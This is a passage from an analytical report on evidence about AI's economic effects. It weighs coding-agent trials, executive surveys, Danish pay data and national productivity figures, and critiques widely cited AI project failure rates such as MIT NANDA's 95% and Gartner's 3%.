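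These results rule out a large immediate jump in merged pull requests from a typical upgrade, but a smaller, useful gain is still possible. A gain of 5% is well inside the interval, and four such gains in a row would compound to 22%. A week is also too short for developers to learn which harder jobs a new model can do. Hua found that developers didn't give the new models noticeably harder tasks, and suggests that the older models could already do most of what they were asked to do. Once an agent can do the usual tasks, a better one helps only if people give it different work, which could explain why Opus 4.5 made a difference and later models didn't.

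### Are the gains lost or late?

A sceptic would say that companies are paying for code that doesn't become anything useful. The flat use of new apps supports this, as does the lack of a clear rise in finished work at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. An optimist would expect the gains to come as developers become more experienced and AI takes over more of the reviewing.

Sceptics are right that, in the recent past, a 23% rise in pull requests did not bring 23% more finished work at the average firm. Those who say the gain has disappeared go too far, because the same data are consistent with a rise in finished work of up to 12%.

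The optimists' case relies more on automated review than on practice. The company with the doubling target shows that automation can handle a large volume of new code, and its stable share of reverts shows no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Its records don't cover whether customers got more features or had more failures. If AI reviewers miss faults that people would have caught, the company has only postponed some of the checking.

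Review is probably not the only bottleneck. The developers in Hua's sample mostly merged their own pull requests without anyone else's approval. If the developers in Demirer and colleagues' data work similarly, few are waiting for a colleague's approval, yet their gains still shrink sharply before release. They may lack testing time or ideas worth finishing. Automating review wouldn't solve those problems or attract users to another 50,000 apps a month.

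A better test would compare firms that automate review with similar firms that use the same coding agents but keep human reviewers. If the first group completed more work over the following year without more outages or repairs, the optimists would be right about review. If that group merged more code but completed no more work, the companies should look for the bottleneck elsewhere.

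## Surveys of firms and national statistics

Few companies outside software have automatic records that follow work from start to finish. Researchers therefore study AI's effect on shops, builders and banks by surveying executives or by examining pay records or national statistics. These sources cover much more of the economy than the trials do, but they measure the effect less directly.

### What executives report

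In *Firm Data on AI*, the largest of these surveys, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the first three countries, the executives belonged to panels run by central banks. The organisers of the American and British panels verify each respondent's job and don't pay for answers, which helps keep out the impostors who spoil many paid online surveys.

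On average, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. AI here includes machine learning for data processing, robots and autonomous vehicles. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41% of firms.

When asked about the previous three years, 89% of executives said that AI hadn't changed their firm's sales per employee, and more than 90% said that it hadn't changed the number of employees. The average reported effect on sales per employee was a gain of 0.29%. For the next three years, the same executives expected a 1.4% gain in sales per employee and a 0.7% fall in employment.

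These averages are less exact than they look. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a "small" change (under 5%) as 2.5%, a "large" one as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. An executive who thinks that AI has added half a percent may well choose "no impact". If AI had in fact added 0.5% at every firm that reported no effect, the average gain would be more than twice as large:

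0.29 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.74%

The forecast has the opposite problem, because a firm that expects a 30% gain is counted as expecting 7.5%. The 12% of firms that expect a large gain account for more than half of the overall forecast of 1.4%. If those firms expected an average gain of 15%, the overall forecast would be about 2.3%.

It is also unclear how much executives can know about AI's effect. A finance director knows the firm's sales and headcount, but has to guess what they would have been without AI, over three years in which prices, demand and staff also changed. Many executives also know the tools mainly second-hand. Those in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

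Yotzov and colleagues respond that executives on the American and British panels have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment. That makes their survey answers more credible than a random guess, but an executive can predict next year's sales without knowing what will cause them. Also, in at least one of the two countries, when executives forecast growth ten percentage points higher than others did, their firms grew only about five points faster. The forecasts are informative, but it makes sense to shrink the extreme ones towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend for project estimates.

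In December 2025, about 3,000 American employees answered the same questions as the executives. They predicted that AI would raise productivity at their employers by 0.9% and employment by 0.5% over three years, whereas American executives predicted a 2.3% gain in productivity and a 1.2% fall in employment. Employees may know less about the firm's plans, and executives may know less about how well the tools work.

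### Why executives' own answers disagree

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, of nearly 750 executives at American firms, mostly chief financial officers. When asked directly, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers calculated a gain of only 0.6% from the same executives' estimates of how much AI had changed revenue and employment.

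The calculation is a subtraction:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 2% and cut its workforce by 1%, revenue per worker rose by about 3%. (The paper uses logarithms, which give nearly the same answer for small changes.)

Baslandze and colleagues describe the difference as a "productivity paradox" in which perceived gains are larger than measured ones. "Measured" is too strong a word, because both figures rest on the same executives' opinions about what AI did, and the 0.6% was not calculated from company accounts. If a finance chief says that AI raised output per worker by 1% to 5% but hardly changed revenue or headcount, the firm counts as 3% in the average for perceived gains and close to zero in the average for "measured" ones. It is unclear why so many executives believe that their staff produce more when the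 firm sells no more and employs no fewer people.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the extra revenue comes later and that some quality improvements don't show up in revenue yet. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain the executives expect for 2026, which is also 1.8% on average, and that this holds in all four sectors studied. The match is suggestive, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. Staff might instead be taking the saved time as leisure, as Suh and Oh concluded in Korea. Firms might be cutting prices, which holds down revenue even when output rises. Or the executives might be overestimating the gain, as the developers in METR's study did.

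The averages also combine firms that invested in AI with firms that didn't. The median executive reported no gain for 2025. More than 40% of firms hadn't invested in AI that year, and median spending was about $2,000, although the median firm had 118 employees. Among firms that had invested, the implied gain was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) later called adoption "widespread but shallow". If most firms have barely started using AI, a small average gain is expected, and it is weak evidence of how much the heavy users gain.

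The two surveys took place in the same months, yet American executives in the first reported a gain of roughly a quarter of a percent over three years, compared with 1.8% in a single year in the second. Wording probably explains some of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which is closer to what the implied figure of 0.6% measures than to "output per worker". If wording matters this much, neither figure is a reliable benchmark for what a particular firm should have gained.

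### Pay and hours in Denmark

Official records avoid some of the problems with executives' opinions. In the latest version of their Danish study, from March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard used surveys from late 2023 and late 2024. Each had about 25,000 responses from workers in 11 occupations especially suited to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The researchers compared how recorded pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

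The study ruled out an average effect above 2% and found no effect even among daily chatbot users, people who reported large productivity gains, and people whose employers encouraged use. Employment of young workers in these occupations did fall in Denmark, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is a good reason to be cautious when a company attributes a smaller workforce to AI.

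How large a productivity gain could be while pay stays flat depends on how much of it employers share with workers. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If all of that saving became extra output and employers passed a third of its value on to workers, pay would rise by only 1%, which the latest version can't rule out. The earlier version did rule out effects above 1%, but if employers passed on a fifth, pay would rise by 0.6%, which is below even that limit. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't look for the rest of the gain in company accounts because their financial records ended in 2022.

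Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of these users to noticeably raise the average. People often change jobs because the new one pays better, so much of the 12-point difference may have nothing to do with AI.

### National productivity in 2026

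American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same quarter because it reports growth since the previous quarter at an annual rate. Productivity rose about 0.9% in three months, which would come to 3.6% over a year at that pace. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other influences on productivity.

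Growth of 2.1% isn't unusual for recent years. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai). That period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded from analysis done mostly in June that AI's effect on national productivity was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

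International comparisons don't help much. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour grew by 2.5% over the same year. That was faster than in the United States, although a smaller share of firms used AI in Britain, according to Yotzov and colleagues' survey. British statisticians had also just changed how they estimate hours worked, and the new method produces higher growth estimates than the old one.

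In November, Furman thought AI had begun to raise productivity a little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calls the signs "debatable and not large". AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. Companies are spending about 2.5% of GDP on data centres and the equipment inside them, and Furman estimates that this spending has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the equipment is imported. GDP can grow this way even if nobody who uses the data centres becomes more productive, so rising GDP isn't evidence that AI tools deliver what their buyers expected.

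In July, Furman put AI's total contribution to productivity since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point. Productivity grew 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% in total, so AI would account for a small part of the growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. He calculated that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, and that this measure had fallen in 2026.

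A useful gain could easily go unnoticed in these statistics. By users' own estimates, the share of American working hours that AI saves has grown by about half a percentage point a year since late 2024. If half of the saved time became output, AI would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Other influences on productivity growth are far larger. In Britain, for example, annual productivity growth fell from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth, and nobody would attribute that drop to AI.

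National statistics are better evidence about very large effects. Yotzov and colleagues summarise economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, which range from a total gain of at most 0.66% over ten years (Daron Acemoglu, for total factor productivity) to an extra 1.5 percentage points every year for ten years (Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, for labour productivity). If AI were already adding 1.5 points a year, American productivity would be growing by only 0.6% a year without it. That is possible, but only if the rest of the economy slowed sharply just as AI use grew rapidly.

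### Computers, electric motors and the case for delay

An important technology has failed to show up in productivity statistics before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s, and many economists attributed this partly to computers. But Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computing didn't measure up to the great inventions of the past.

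*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, compares computers with electric motors. Rinehart (2026) summarised it in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. A steam-powered factory had a large central engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing only the engine with an electric motor brought a limited gain. Giving each machine its own motor brought a larger gain because machines could then stand wherever the work required, but it meant redesigning the factory and often building a new one. Owners whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait, so decades passed between the first power stations and the main rise in factory productivity.

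A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its forms, meetings and approvals is in a similar position to the owner who replaced only the engine. So is a software firm whose developers write code faster but wait just as long for reviews.

The delay may be shorter for AI than for electricity, because a firm doesn't need a new building to use AI and can change an approval rule in a week if the people involved agree. Reaching agreement can take a long time, though. The analogy also relies on a technology that people remember because it succeeded. In 1987, a seller of expert systems could have made the same argument for patience, and within five years companies had stopped using most of the systems that Gill followed up.

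Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) gave a more precise account of the delay, which they called the productivity J-curve. New technologies of this kind require firms to invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as training and redesigned processes. While staff do this work, their hours count as an input but what they create doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the firm sells more because of the redesign, but statisticians don't count the redesign as an input, so measured productivity is too high. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), has since published a version for AI.

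Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In year 1, it moves ten of them from production to redesigning how the firm works with AI. The redesign costs $1 million in lost output, is worth the same amount, and loses that value evenly over the next five years. The ten workers then return to production, and with the new process all 100 workers produce 12% more than before.

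| Year | Workers in production | Output sold | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 to 6, each year | 100 | $11.2 million | $112,000 | $110,000 |

True output in year 1 counts the $1 million redesign as something the workers produced. From year 2 on, it is $200,000 a year lower than measured output because the redesign wears out. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% in year 1, although true productivity doesn't change. In year 2, measured productivity rises by 24% and true productivity by 10%. The errors cancel out over years 1 to 6, when measured output (9.0 + 5 × 11.2) and true output (10.0 + 5 × 11.0) both total $65 million.

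Now suppose the redesign turns out to be useless. Then the ten workers produced nothing of value in year 1, and the measured figure of $90,000 was correct. An outsider with the firm's accounts can't tell until year 2 whether the firm is investing its employees' time or wasting it. Valuing the redesign at cost assumes that it will work. An analyst could use the firm's share price instead, but that also depends on expectations about AI.

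### What would count against delay

In *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, urges policymakers to look for early signs in the data and says that "Transformations take time" (Daly, 2026). She is right, but the statement gives no date, so no result can contradict it. Low productivity can be explained as the dip before the recovery, and high productivity as the start of the recovery. Counts of failed projects have a related weakness, because a project that has earned nothing after six months may have failed or may just need more time.

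Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase", the recovery after the initial dip. Productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, no faster than the average since 2019, which gives that claim little support. Coding agents may have caused another dip by starting a new round of reorganisation, and further rounds may follow as AI improves, but this explanation makes the J-curve theory even harder to refute.

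A J-curve can hide no more output than the diverted workers would have produced, which puts a rough limit on the size of the dip. In the Danish data, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, and about 26% of new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace. If each of these users had one new task, about 4% of users were doing that kind of work. Even at a day a week each, this would take up less than 1% of all users' working time. So unmeasured investment of this kind was probably hiding only a small gain, at least in Denmark in late 2024.

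Another 35% of the new tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers, for example, now have to detect homework written by AI. This work may continue for as long as people use the tools, in which case it won't produce a recovery later.

Furman's description of American firms in July also suggests that the J-curve is only part of the explanation. Some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet, which puts them in the curve's dip. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. Most haven't used it on a serious scale, which explains their small gains without any hidden investment. Their gains could grow quickly if they used AI more, or they could go through a dip first.

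Baslandze and colleagues' survey offers an early test of the idea that revenue is merely delayed. Executives expected the implied gain to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. The idea will be more credible if the same firms' later answers imply a gain near 1.8% for 2026, and less credible if the gain is still about 0.6% and executives now expect the jump in 2027.

A stronger test would use company accounts, since executives can be wrong about the past as well as the future. Researchers would record now which firms are moving staff to redesign work around AI, and how many staff each one moves, then pair each firm with a similar one that uses the same tools without the redesign. If the J-curve theory is right, the first group's sales per employee will fall behind the second group's and then overtake them. A reasonable fixed deadline would be the end of 2029, by which time the extra sales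 should at least have made up for the output lost during the redesign. If the firms that redesigned their work are still level or behind then, the theory will have failed for them.

Some of the data for such a test already exists. Yotzov and colleagues match their British survey to company accounts and plan to repeat the questions about AI twice a year. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.5% over three years, so the forecast period ends in early 2028.

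## Where the headline failure rates come from

Failure rates get more attention than the averages in large executive surveys. The best-known figures are that 80% of AI projects fail, 95% of organisations get no return, and only 3% save as much as they hoped. Each figure depends on whom the researchers counted, how they defined success and how long they waited for results. Knowing who benefits from a figure also helps in judging it.

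### The 95% from MIT

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, contains two versions of its best-known claim. In one, 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. In the other, 5% of "integrated AI pilots" bring in millions and most of the rest have no measurable effect on profit. These versions differ because a company with one success among twenty pilots counts as a success in the first, even though 95% of its pilots failed. *Everyone Has a Pilot and a Copilot* (Bakker, 2025) added a third version, in which the 5% is a share of publicly disclosed pilots.

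The 5% appears to come from figures on tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task. In the sample, 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The other 95% includes the 40% of organisations that had never evaluated one and the 40% that had evaluated one but not piloted it. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter put a tool into production.

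This count excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. MIT NANDA estimates that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation, but discounts these because chatbots mainly help individuals rather than increase profits. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a claim of zero return.

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had "remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. This test was looser than the headline about profit suggests, because the effect did not have to appear in the company's accounts. It was also stricter in one way, because a modest gain did not count.

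Press accounts differ on the sample. AI News reported 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders, while Gizmodo's *The AI Report That's Spooking Wall Street* reported 150 executive interviews. MIT NANDA describes an interview sample of 52 organisations, and warns that sample sizes vary by category and that the sample may not represent the wider market. Five percent of 52 is two or three organisations. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 16%.

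The observation period was probably too short for many projects. Large companies took nine months or longer to move from pilot to full use, so many pilots that began after autumn 2024 would still have been unfinished when the report came out.

Critics responded quickly. The analyst firm Futuriom questioned the report's evidence and conclusions in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). Some of the report's own numbers are also hard to reconcile with the 5% figure. MIT NANDA states that tools reached deployment about 67% of the time when companies worked with an outside partner and 33% when they built the tools themselves. If even the lower rate is 33%, the rate for all pilots should be far above 5%. Elsewhere, however, the report labels almost the same percentages as shares of all deployments, in which case they would not be success rates.

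The report does support the narrower claim that, in mid-2025, few of these organisations had a task-specific AI tool that anyone there credited with a large gain. However, staff at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work.

MIT NANDA blames the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or remember, and names its own framework among the technologies that will help. Serokell builds AI systems for businesses, and its *Beyond the Hype* uses the 95% figure and the apparent advantage of outside partners to argue for hiring one. These interests help explain why a figure from such a small sample became so well known, though they don't make it wrong.

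### RAND and the 80%

People often credit RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, with finding that 80% of AI projects fail. Blake (2026), in *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, attributes the figure to "RAND's own research", but RAND didn't measure it. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. They mention the 80% figure in passing, with the qualifier "by some estimates". Their interviews are useful evidence about the causes of failure, but can't be used to estimate how often projects fail.

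An earlier, similar figure comes from Gartner, which predicted in 2018 that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. People have since repeated this forecast of errors as if it were a count of failed projects. The prediction is a likely source of the 80% figure, and it predates generative AI products such as ChatGPT.

Blake also reports that $547 billion of the $684 billion invested in AI in 2025 brought none of the intended return, and presents RAND's 80% as a separate finding. But $547 billion is 80% of $684 billion. Someone probably multiplied total spending by the failure rate, in which case the two figures are one estimate. The multiplication also assumes that failed projects cost as much on average as successful ones, which is unlikely if companies stop failing projects early.

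### Why an unreported result may still exist

According to MIT News, the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute is a new venture by Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT. Its count is much larger than MIT NANDA's, covering nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms (Stoller, 2026, *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*). Only 3% of the projects, or about 500, have a reported financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue. Of the 479 projects that name Anthropic or its model Claude, twelve have one, or about 2.5%.

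The 3% combines two things: how many projects have a financial result, and how many of those results companies make public. If companies publish every result, 3% of projects have one. If they publish one in ten, 30% of projects have one:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish what they gain from AI. Domino's, the pizza chain, spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices, and used to pay consultants thousands of dollars a month for this, according to the company that runs the agents. If the consultants cost $5,000 a month, Domino's saves almost $59,000 a year. That is an excellent return, but far too little to mention to shareholders. Other companies may not have measured the benefit in money, or may not want competitors to know about it. American companies also have a legal reason to be cautious, because they may not make materially misleading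 statements in their annual filings, as MarketScale points out in an article on another study of AI at S&P 500 firms.

If companies don't report gains from AI, that is still some evidence that the gains aren't very large. A chief executive who had cut the company's costs by 10% with AI would want investors to know. Goldman Sachs analyzed the quarterly calls that S&P 500 companies hold with investors and found that executives at a record 70% of the companies brought up AI, but few gave hard numbers (Fortune, 2026). The AIDE count therefore suggests that gains big enough to boast about are rare, but it doesn't measure how many projects pay for themselves.

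An earlier count of S&P 500 earnings calls, from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, found that companies reported tangible returns 21% of the time. That is seven times AIDE's share, probably because this count included benefits other than money. One North, which published the figure, treated every unreported result as a failure when it concluded that most initiatives "are still failing to deliver".

### Gartner's 3% and the choice of what to count

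Gartner announced its own 3% figure in October 2026, at a conference for HR executives. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 97% of organisations can't achieve the cost savings they want "through productivity alone". Journalists then described the remaining 3% in at least three other ways. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) described them as having met their productivity and savings goals. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) described them as exceeding their targets. The headline of *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (Kelly, 2026) described them as the only companies to have recorded any savings.

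Suppose a company wants to cut costs by 20%. If it cuts them by 15%, it fails by Gartner's wording but succeeds by Kelly's headline. If it cuts them by exactly 20%, it meets its goal but doesn't exceed it. If 12 of those 20 percentage points come from faster work and 8 from cancelling a supplier's contract, it hasn't reached its goal through productivity alone, so it falls among the 97% under Gartner's wording.

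The number of missed targets also depends on how ambitious the targets were. Companies could lower the failure rate by expecting less, without saving any more money. Gartner's 97% figure is therefore evidence that results fell short of expectations at many companies, but not of how much those companies saved. Gibson gives sample sizes for two other Gartner surveys, of 297 HR chiefs and 1,865 employees, but neither a sample nor a period for the 97%.

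The same results can produce very different failure rates, depending on whether a study counts initiatives or companies. A year earlier, Gartner (2025) reported that one in five AI initiatives achieved a measurable return. If every initiative had that chance of success, independently of the others, and each company ran five, then 80% of initiatives would fail, but only 33% of companies (0.8^5) would have no success at all.

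The results also depend on who is surveyed. In October 2025, Gartner found that 88% of HR leaders saw no significant business value from AI tools, while 62% of employees in a separate survey said AI had saved them time. Both groups could be right, because saved time often doesn't lead to extra output.

### The favourable surveys

More encouraging findings need the same scrutiny. Hale (2026), in *The progress is real*, reported in November that the consultancy Deloitte had found some firms finally seeing a return on AI, though they lacked insight into what works. Deloitte sells advice on that subject. "Some firms" is also compatible with almost any failure rate, so if 3% of firms were getting a return, Deloitte's claim and Gartner's could both be true.

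Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) compares large companies that measure growth with those that measure only efficiency. A company whose sales have risen has more reason to measure growth, and a company that looks at more outcomes is more likely to find a good one, so the comparison doesn't show that measuring growth nearly triples the chance of a strong return.

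Surveys with more modest definitions of success produce failure rates between the extremes. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) cites a McKinsey finding that 37% of companies had seen AI affect their bottom line. In a PwC survey cited by TechSpot, 56% of 4,454 chief executives had seen no cost or revenue benefit, so at most 44% had seen one. Respondents to such surveys may have approved the spending themselves, which would give them a reason to see a benefit.

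| Count | Unit | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, via Stoller | Projects | The company reports a financial result | 3% |
| Gartner in 2026, via Gibson | Organisations | Desired savings through productivity alone | 3% |
| MIT NANDA | Organisations | Someone credits a task-specific tool with a marked, lasting gain | 5% |
| Gartner in 2025 | Initiatives | A measurable return | 20% |
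| McKinsey, via Estrada | Companies | An effect on the bottom line | 37% |
| PwC, via TechSpot | Chief executives | Any cost or revenue benefit | Up to 44% |

Averaging these figures or reading them as a trend would be misleading, because differences in the second and third columns could account for most of the variation, even if every company had the same experience with AI.

### Ordinary failure and profitable failure

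A failure rate for AI is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Ryseff and colleagues repeated the estimate that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects, which implies a rate of about 40% for the others. That rate also depends on how failure is defined. In 1994, the Standish Group, an American research firm, classed only 16% of software projects as successes, meaning they were on time, on budget and had every planned feature. Companies cancelled 31% and finished the other 53% late, over budget or with fewer features. The failure rate for ordinary software projects was therefore 31% if only cancelled projects count, or 84% if the flawed ones count too, so an 80% failure rate for AI could be much worse than ordinary software's or about the same.

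In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef objected that Standish's definition of success mostly measures how well managers forecast. A manager who doubles the budget before starting can meet the definition more easily. Gartner's figure has the same weakness.

Companies that experiment a lot expect most of their ideas to fail. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results. One success, a small change to how Bing displayed advertisements, was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

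The same can be true of AI pilots. Suppose a company runs 20 pilots at $100,000 each, and 19 produce nothing. It spends another $500,000 to introduce the successful tool across the company, which then saves $1.5 million a year for three years:

- Cost: 20 × $0.1 million + $0.5 million = $2.5 million
- Benefit: 3 × $1.5 million = $4.5 million

The company gains $2 million even though 95% of its pilots fail. With these costs and benefits, pilots are worthwhile on average if more than 2.5% of them succeed. If the company had introduced all 20 tools before checking whether they worked, the failure rate would have been the same, but the company would have spent $12 million and lost $7.5 million.

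Luck also affects failure rates. If each pilot independently has a 5% chance of success, 36% of companies that run 20 pilots will have no successes (0.95^20). Each will have lost $2 million on a sensible bet, and a survey will count it among the organisations with zero return.

The example shows why counting abandoned projects is a poor way to judge a company. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Unclear goals are a bad sign, but that group includes both firms that dropped one weak project out of twenty and firms that dropped them all. The example doesn't show that real AI pilots pay off, because it assumes a large success and cheap failures, and the published failure rates don't measure the size of successes or the cost of failures.

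### What an informative failure rate would need

Researchers would have to list every project when it starts, not when someone announces it or remembers it in an interview. They would record each project's cost and expected benefit as numbers and decide when to measure the result. Measuring only once, after a year, would be too early for many projects, since PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports a payback period of five to six years at large firms. People outside the project would then compare the result with similar work done without the tool. The researchers would publish total costs and benefits along with the number of failures, so readers could tell cheap failures from expensive ones.

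Companies often don't know how to measure a project's success or when to shut it down, according to Gartner data that Gross (2026) reports in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully*. In the same research, Gartner found that about 11% of organisations didn't know what their own function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025, so they can't calculate a return.

Researchers should keep unmeasured projects separate from failed ones. If 10 projects out of 100 show a gain, 30 show none and nobody has measured the other 60, the success rate is between 10% and 70%. Counting the 60 as failures would produce a headline failure rate of 90%. Measuring even 20 of the 60, chosen at random, would give a much better estimate.

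## What workers say before and after using AI tools

A company that hasn't measured what it gained from an AI tool can still ask the people who use it. A common account is that these people start out enthusiastic, find the tool disappointing and end up resigned to expecting little from it. Researchers can test this only by asking the same people before and after they use the tool, because people tend to misremember what they expected.

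### Eight weeks with Copilot

In 2025, 175 employees of the North Carolina Department of Transportation tried Microsoft 365 Copilot for eight weeks. Most (81%) had rarely or never used it before. Shoghli and colleagues surveyed the employees before they had access and again in the final week, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about Copilot's usefulness, its ease of use, their trust in it and their intention to use it. The analysis covers 124 people who completed both surveys and didn't give every statement the same rating.

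Shoghli and colleagues used an algorithm to group employees who gave similar answers in the first survey. This produced groups of 35 "Skeptics", 70 "Cautiously Positive" users and 19 "Champions". The table shows results for the same people in both surveys.

| Average rating, before → after | All 124 | Skeptics | Champions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 → 3.62 | 3.05 → 3.05 | 4.75 → 3.95 |
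| Ease of use | 3.60 → 3.69 | 3.18 → 3.54 | 4.61 → 4.13 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 → 3.88 | 3.09 → 3.36 | 4.66 → 4.17 |
| Trust | 3.20 → 3.24 | 2.61 → 2.84 | 4.22 → 3.53 |

Based on their answers at the end, 13 of the 19 Champions (68%) had moved to a less enthusiastic group and 14 of the 35 Skeptics (40%) to a more enthusiastic one. Shoghli and colleagues suggest that Copilot fell short of the Champions' high expectations and exceeded the Skeptics' low ones.

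But some movement from both ends towards the middle would have happened even if nobody had used Copilot. People's answers vary from day to day, so someone whose usual answer is 4.2 may give 4.7 on a good day. A group chosen for its very high answers will include more than its share of people having a good day, so its average will tend to fall the next time. For the same reason, the average of a group chosen for low answers will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

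Running the comparison backwards, from final attitudes to initial ones, shows how much it could explain. Nine of the 15 people who ended as Champions (60%) had started out less enthusiastic, and ten of the 31 who ended as Skeptics (32%) had started out more positive. These shares are not much smaller than the 68% and 40% in the other direction. Overall, 23 people moved up and 21 moved down. Some surely did change their minds about Copilot, but the percentages can't show how many. Estimating that would have required a similar group of employees who answered both surveys without getting Copilot.

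Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall in the average usefulness rating, because it affects groups picked for extreme answers and this average includes everybody. It could still play a part if employees joined the pilot when they were unusually enthusiastic, but then their trust and intention to use Copilot should have fallen too, and neither did. A change in wording may explain some of the drop, since the first survey asked whether Copilot would help and the second asked whether it had. Even after the fall, the average rating was closer to "agree" than to "neutral".

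Employees were disappointed mostly with particular uses of Copilot. Before the pilot, about 73% expected to use it for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. For presentations, the share fell from 62% to 34%, while for summarising it rose from 89% to 92%. The share concerned about accuracy fell from about 74% to 44%, while the share concerned about jobs and skills rose from 18% to 44%. These changes suggest that employees hadn't simply decided Copilot didn't work, since that should have made more of them worry about its accuracy and fewer about its effect on their skills.

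### Students who used AI to plan research

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked students what they expected from AI in research and what they thought of it afterwards. Teams of undergraduates and graduate students, some with AI and some without, wrote one-page research proposals on machine learning and language processing, then revised them a week later.

The students with AI expected it to speed up their thinking, rating the likely speed-up at 3.53 on a five-point scale where 3 meant "moderately faster" and 4 "significantly faster", but afterwards they rated the actual speed-up at 3.21. However, they found AI more helpful than expected (3.25 before, 3.57 after), trusted it slightly more (2.73 before, 2.93 after) and needed less effort than expected to fix its output.

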